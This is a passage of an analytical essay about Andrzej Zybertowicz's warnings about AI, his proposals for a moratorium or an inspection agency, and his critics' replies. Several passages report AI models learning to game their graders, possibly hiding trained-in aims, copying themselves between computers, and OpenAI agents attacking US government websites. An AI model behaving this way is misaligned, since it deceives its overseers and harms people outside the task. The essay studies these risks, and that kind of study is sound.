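His second measure is to deliberately create institutions and zones cut off from the network, and to encourage a fashion for living offline. He was promoting this idea by October 2017, when he called for "cyber-free social institutions" at the CYBERSEC conference in Kraków, according to EUobserver. These enclaves are his most practical proposal. A school or a parish can start one without waiting for China, and a ministry that can work on paper will keep working during a cyberattack. The enclaves would help people in his second scenario keep some habits of independent thought, but they would not slow an AI laboratory or protect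 people from the kind of AI he describes in the third.

The interview in *La Repubblica* of 19 June 2020 was titled "Dear supporters of the Enlightenment, you have lost. Now it's our turn". As Dziennik.pl summarises it, Zybertowicz asked for a moratorium on acceleration and also said that the speeding car in his comparison has to stop. Taken literally, a moratorium on acceleration would let new products keep arriving as fast as they did in 2020, while a full stop would prevent any from arriving. The summary gives no duration or enforcer for either measure.

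In Skierniewice in March 2025, he called instead for international regulation of AI and for an institution on the scale of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. He said there was no more time for debates and that AI would slip out of control without such an institution. He cited Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who had called for similar bodies. The atomic agency allows states to have nuclear power but checks that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. An AI agency on this model would be permanent and would let most development continue under inspection, so there would be no need to decide how long a halt should last.

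He does not say what the inspectors would inspect. Wójcik-Brzezińska reports that he listed three ways AI acts on the world: language models such as ChatGPT, smartphones, and the algorithms that run social media in the background. An agency responsible for all of these would supervise most of the digital economy, a far bigger job than preventing people from losing control of AI, which could be done by concentrating on the few companies that train the most capable models.

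In his essay for *Teologia Polityczna*, Zybertowicz wants firm regulation of new technologies, starting with AI, but never uses the word "moratorium". *Cyfrowa dżuma* objects to a race "without adequate safeguards", which leaves open whether a race with them would be acceptable. Over ten years, then, his alarm has grown while his remedy has become milder and more focused on AI.

He may have concluded that a general halt is impossible. His view of people is a deeper reason. He told Domarecki that many people, perhaps most, either lack the genetic endowment for self-critical thinking or live in surroundings that do not reward it. He offers no evidence for the genetic claim. In the essay he writes that rational argument cannot overcome the lobbying, polarization and hidden interests blocking regulation. Somebody who believes both things has little reason to expect voters to demand a moratorium,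 although the 2015 book relied on democratic control to restrain the elites. These beliefs are also hard to reconcile with his lecturing to the public in Skierniewice.

Two international appeals set more definite terms. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It is unclear whether Zybertowicz signed or commented on either.

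Both appeals cover only advanced AI and would leave existing chatbots, smartphones and social media feeds as they are. They address the fear behind his third scenario but would do little about the second, which he considers more likely. In that scenario, digital products much like today's wear down people's judgement until they accept an authoritarian order. His older proposal for a moratorium on technology in general would address this, but nearly every government would have to agree on which inventions it covered, and it would delay useful inventions along with harmful ones. He has yet to say which moratorium he would choose if he could have only one, or how anyone would check that China was complying.

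## Where his critics disagree and what the evidence shows

Few people have published arguments that name Zybertowicz and dispute his warnings about AI. Magala, Stylec and Rosińska reviewed his work on technology in general. The only long reply to the AI warnings appears to be *AI: Humanity's Doom or Salvation?*, which Maciej Michalewski wrote in 2024 after watching one of Zybertowicz's lectures. Michalewski heads Element, which sells recruitment automation software, and published the polemic on its blog. His arguments would still need an answer if Zybertowicz, who studies hidden interests, pointed out that Michalewski earns his living from automation.

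Michalewski goes through the lecture claim by claim, restating each in words he calls "more or less" accurate, so some of the phrasing may be Michalewski's. Zybertowicz replied on X by 6 June 2024, and Michalewski answered him there.

Other Poles who wrote about AI risk in 2026 were mostly reacting to news from America and should not be counted as Zybertowicz's critics. The journalist Bogusław Chrabota holds a similar view to his. In *AI zaczyna być zagrożeniem jak atom. Potrzebne są podobne ograniczenia* (2026) ("AI is becoming a threat like the atom. Similar limits are needed"), he calls for restrictions like those on nuclear technology. Jakub Growiec, a Warsaw economist and adviser to the National Bank of Poland, is also close to Zybertowicz's position and has a section headed *AI Doom* on his university web page. In *Existential Risk from Transformative AI* (2024), he calls the arrival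 of transformative AI a "filter" for human civilization. His January 2026 essay *On visions of a good future for humanity* describes a superintelligence able to take over every key decision about civilization's course. Tomasz Sójka is more hopeful. In Rzeczpospolita's *AI może pomóc zaatakować elektrownię lub bank. Ale nie jesteśmy bezradni* (2026) ("AI can help attack a power plant or a bank. But we are not helpless"), he treats catastrophic forecasts as useful warnings but trusts human wisdom and inventiveness. The computer scientist Piotr Sankowski denies that AI will kill everyone.

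### Is catastrophe a serious risk?

According to Michalewski, Zybertowicz told his audience that at least 10% of researchers see a serious risk of AI eliminating humans, and that no aircraft manufacturer would release a model with a 10% risk of catastrophe. Michalewski replies that nobody knows who calculated this 10% or how, and he thinks nobody can calculate it.

The lecture seems to have confused a share of researchers with a probability. Both figures probably come from surveys by the research group AI Impacts. Its 2022 survey of people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences received 738 responses, a response rate of about 17%. Some respondents estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median answer was 10%. Others gave a median of 5% for the chance of the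 same outcome from future AI advances of any kind. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so either the wording influenced the answers or the two groups happened to differ.

In the next survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues reported that between 38% and 51% of the 2,778 respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Zybertowicz's version therefore understates how many researchers were worried. Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin had already used the aircraft comparison in the *New York Times* in March 2023, asking readers whether they would board a plane if half its engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing.

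Michalewski is right that the figure isn't based on a calculation. Engineers get an aircraft's failure rate from tests and millions of flights, whereas the surveys collected the hunches of people who build AI but have no record of forecasting extinctions. Still, no regulator would certify an aircraft whose manufacturer said the risk of a crash was incalculable. The comparison is more convincing as an argument about who has to prove what before a launch than as a statement about odds.

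The surveys are out of date, because the respondents had not seen the AI of 2026. In November of that year Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), he is worried because training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, said at the same event that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under control.

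In September, Sankowski gave the opposite view in an interview with Czarnecka (2026) in *Czy AI nas zabije?* ("Will AI kill us?"). His main reason was that people control AI and decide how to use it, which is the point in dispute. He was answering a widely reported warning from Jacob Coxon, a former employee of Anthropic and OpenAI, whom he considers incompetent. Coxon expects AI to copy itself between computers like a virus, and Sankowski says that language models are too big for that. The leading models are too big for home computers, but companies routinely move them between data centres, so their size makes such copying harder but does not rule it out.

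Some experts disagree mainly about timing. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. On that view, Christiano's three years are probably too short, but a 20% chance is still worrying.

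Some critics also suspect that warnings about AI are advertising. Marcin Marciniak, a dean at the University of Gdańsk, says in naTemat.pl's *AI przejmie kontrolę nad światem?* ("Will AI take control of the world?") that warnings usually appear when a company announces a new model. But companies released models so often in 2026 that almost any warning would have fallen near a launch. The suspicion is fair when the head of an AI company gives the warning, but Zybertowicz doesn't sell AI models.

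Michalewski's better arguments concern the machines themselves. To Zybertowicz's charge that AI systems are black boxes, he answers that human brains are too, that a system's safety does not depend on its transparency, and that AI may one day help people understand both kinds of network. The comparison with brains holds up to a point, since people trust surgeons without examining their neurons. But they do so because they have long experience of human motives, and because a surgeon is one person whom colleagues and courts can stop. Similar grounds for trust are missing with AI because, as Christiano worries, a model that has learned to please its graders may behave just like one that helps people until the grading stops.

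Michalewski also expects a higher intelligence to look after a lower one, as people look after dogs. He thinks AI would protect the diversity of life because it feeds on information. He adds that humans have wiped out relatively few species, and those through thoughtlessness rather than on purpose. But thoughtlessness is the danger Zybertowicz has in mind, and it was enough to drive those species extinct. Even a well-kept dog does not choose where it lives or whether it breeds, and people in that position would be close to what Zybertowicz means by dehumanization.

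His example of thoughtlessness is an AI that is asked to cut the maintenance costs of its own infrastructure, works out that metal corrodes less without oxygen, and removes the oxygen from the atmosphere. Michalewski calls this absurd, and he is right about the engineering. The atmosphere holds about a million billion tonnes of oxygen, and removing it would cost vastly more than protecting the metal from corrosion. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives a more careful version in *Human Compatible* (2019), where a system told to reverse the acidification of the oceans finds a fast chemical reaction that also uses up a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen. In both stories, the instruction leaves out something so obvious that nobody thought to mention it.

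Michalewski's main objection is that people always build safeguards around risky technology. He cites laboratories that work with dangerous viruses, and the Manhattan Project, whose scientists analysed the risks of the first nuclear test and judged them acceptable. But those physicists could calculate the risks, and Michalewski himself says that nobody can do this for AI. Physicists' calculations could also be badly wrong. In 1954 the American Castle Bravo test exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force because its designers had misjudged one of the lithium isotopes in the fuel. Michalewski grants that laboratories sometimes fail, but says this shows imperfect safeguards rather than disregard for risk. That is a fair defence of the people who work there, but it does not help much if a single failure could leave no chance to recover.

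Recent events also count against "always". Bendyk (2026), in *Sztuczna apokalipsa* ("Artificial apocalypse"), reports that OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the websites of three American government bodies in the summer of 2026. They failed to get data from the Department of Education's civil rights office. They took already public information from the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it on an open forum. Experts told the public that nothing serious had happened, and the incidents were far less serious than extinction. But they show that a leading company released agents before it could reliably control them, which is roughly what Zybertowicz and Zybertowicz mean by a race without adequate safeguards.

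The evidence so far suggests the risk is serious enough to need a response, but nobody has a reliable estimate of it. A direct test would be to have one team train hidden aims into a model and another try to find them. If the second team kept succeeding as models grew more capable, and incidents like the summer's became rarer, Michalewski's confidence in safeguards would be well founded. If the second team began to fail, Zybertowicz would have better grounds for alarm than any survey could provide.

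### Does slowing down cost more than it saves?

Michalewski compares techno-pessimism to looking a child dying of cancer in the eye and admitting that "we are not doing everything we can". He argues that technological development is the main cause of growing human well-being, citing life expectancy as evidence. He hopes that AI will speed up work on nuclear fusion and find patterns in data on forests, soils and water that older methods miss. He argues that anyone who delays this progress because of what he calls terrifying visions should have to count the people who die in the meantime.

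Zybertowicz accepts part of this, since he counts medical diagnosis among AI's good uses. But in 2025 he told Wójcik-Brzezińska that no AI model had yet made a scientific discovery on its own. AI models have since solved open problems in mathematics, so both the technology's possible gains and the power he fears are larger than he allowed.

In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, Microsoft tested its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians on simulated medical cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests before naming the disease. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

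These are large differences, and a correct diagnosis can save some patients' lives. But the cases were simulated, and the child in Michalewski's example presumably already has a diagnosis and lacks a cure. A halt to training more powerful models would not take the existing system away from any hospital, although it would probably slow improvements, since Microsoft first built MAI-DxO as a layer that coordinates general language models. The moratorium on technological acceleration that Zybertowicz proposed in 2020, as Dziennik.pl reported, could have delayed medical tools of every kind. His later call for inspection of AI would harm patients much less, so the objection is strongest against the moratorium, which he seems to have abandoned.

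The usual reply is that people can recover from a delay but not from extinction. Whether that justifies a halt depends on how much the halt would reduce the risk of extinction, and a rough calculation gives a threshold. Suppose AI is about to cure every cancer, and a halt postpones the cure by one year. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, and about 8.2 billion people are alive. If we count only people alive now, the halt prevents more deaths than it causes if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 10 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.12 percentage points. If AI were about to prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths a year from every cause, the threshold would rise to about 0.7 points. Counting future generations would lower the threshold.

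Both thresholds are far below the surveys' 10%, but the case for a halt depends on how much it would reduce the risk, and nobody has measured that. A year's halt might reduce the risk a great deal if researchers used it to learn to detect hidden aims in models. If careful companies stopped while careless ones caught up, it might increase the risk, and the cancer patients would have died for nothing. Their deaths are also a reason to be wary of the reply, because later generations may make up the delay but the people who died during it cannot. The same arithmetic could also justify halting almost anything that somebody thinks has a small chance of causing extinction, so the argument needs independent evidence that the danger is real.

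Michalewski is less opposed to restraint than his rhetoric suggests. He wants progress to be both safe and as fast as possible, and he rejects "zero oversight". He writes that engineers at DeepMind should be free to concentrate on research, while company managers and governments take responsibility for preventing catastrophe through secure laboratories and procedures. A government that took this seriously would need inspectors, which Zybertowicz has also asked for. The two men disagree about how much progress should be slowed to make room for inspection.

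To choose between them, a government would need to estimate how many lives a year depend on models more capable than today's, rather than on wider use of existing ones, and how much safer a year of delay would make the next generation. Nobody has yet produced either estimate. Hospitals could supply much of the data for the first by tracking patients' survival as well as diagnostic accuracy. For the second, AI companies would have to say in advance what they would do with the year.

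### Can anyone agree on a halt?

According to Michalewski, Zybertowicz said in the lecture that people need a catastrophe caused by AI, neither too strong nor too weak, to convince them to slow its development. The good scenario in his later essay involves millions of victims, which is moderate only compared with extinction.

Michalewski calls this naive. He writes that wars are such catastrophes, that hardly a century has passed without one, and that people have learned nothing from them. The Second World War produced extermination camps, and new wars still begin when a ruler wants them.

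States have learned a few specific things from wars. After the gas attacks of the First World War, governments agreed in 1925 to ban the use of chemical weapons, though some states have used gas since. Michalewski mentions the ban as an example of human caution, a few paragraphs after denying that wars teach anything. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a problem for both men's arguments, because it shows that a near miss can be enough when both sides recognise it as one. The crisis killed very few people, yet within a year Washington and Moscow had set up a direct line between their leaders and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

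A disaster might just as easily make matters worse. If AI agents shut down a power grid and Washington blamed Beijing, the likely response would be more spending on AI. Zybertowicz allows for something like this in his authoritarian scenario.

Someone at the lecture asked him twice why he despaired of controlling AI when humanity controls biological weapons. By Michalewski's account, he talked instead about chemical weapons, which are easier to control because gas molecules do not multiply. A good answer would have been that the convention banning biological weapons came into force in 1975 without an inspectorate, and that the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme in breach of it. States have mostly refrained from using germs in war, perhaps because germs are poor weapons. AI is useful every day, so the temptation to break a moratorium would be much greater.

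Events in 2026 give some support to the view that argument can persuade people without a catastrophe. Czarnecka reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Altman and Musk in backing Amodei's September appeal for a slowdown. Coxon had just said that people in the industry felt compelled to take part in the race, and had called for an international institution to control its pace. None of this was binding, but it is more than a reader of Zybertowicz's essay would expect reasoned argument to achieve.

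The American government was harder to persuade. Chrabota quotes Donald Trump, speaking on an Irish golf course that September, as saying that whoever has the advantage in AI will win. Trump's tone had softened by early November, when Reuters, in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026), quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. That condition rules out a unilateral American halt but not a treaty that also bound China. But a verified halt would need very robust regulation, and on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

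Even willing parties would have to agree on what to limit. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies accept limits, revised over time, on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

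OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of ten means that, on average, the model's uncertainty about the next word is equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely words.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by earning rewards for completing tasks. A company could then stay under the limit while its agents became better at acting in the world, the ability Zybertowicz has most reason to fear.

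The lack of an agreed measure is a practical obstacle to the agency he wants. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, but two leading AI companies that both say they favour pacing cannot yet agree on what to measure. Computing power would be easier to track because the largest training runs need data centres that are hard to hide, but better methods keep reducing the amount needed for a given ability.

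The strongest proof that a halt is possible would be an agreement between the United States and China that let each side's inspectors into the other's data centres. Weaker evidence could come much sooner if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed on one measure, let outsiders check it and then delayed a profitable model because of it. That would show that Zybertowicz was wrong to think only a disaster could slow the race.
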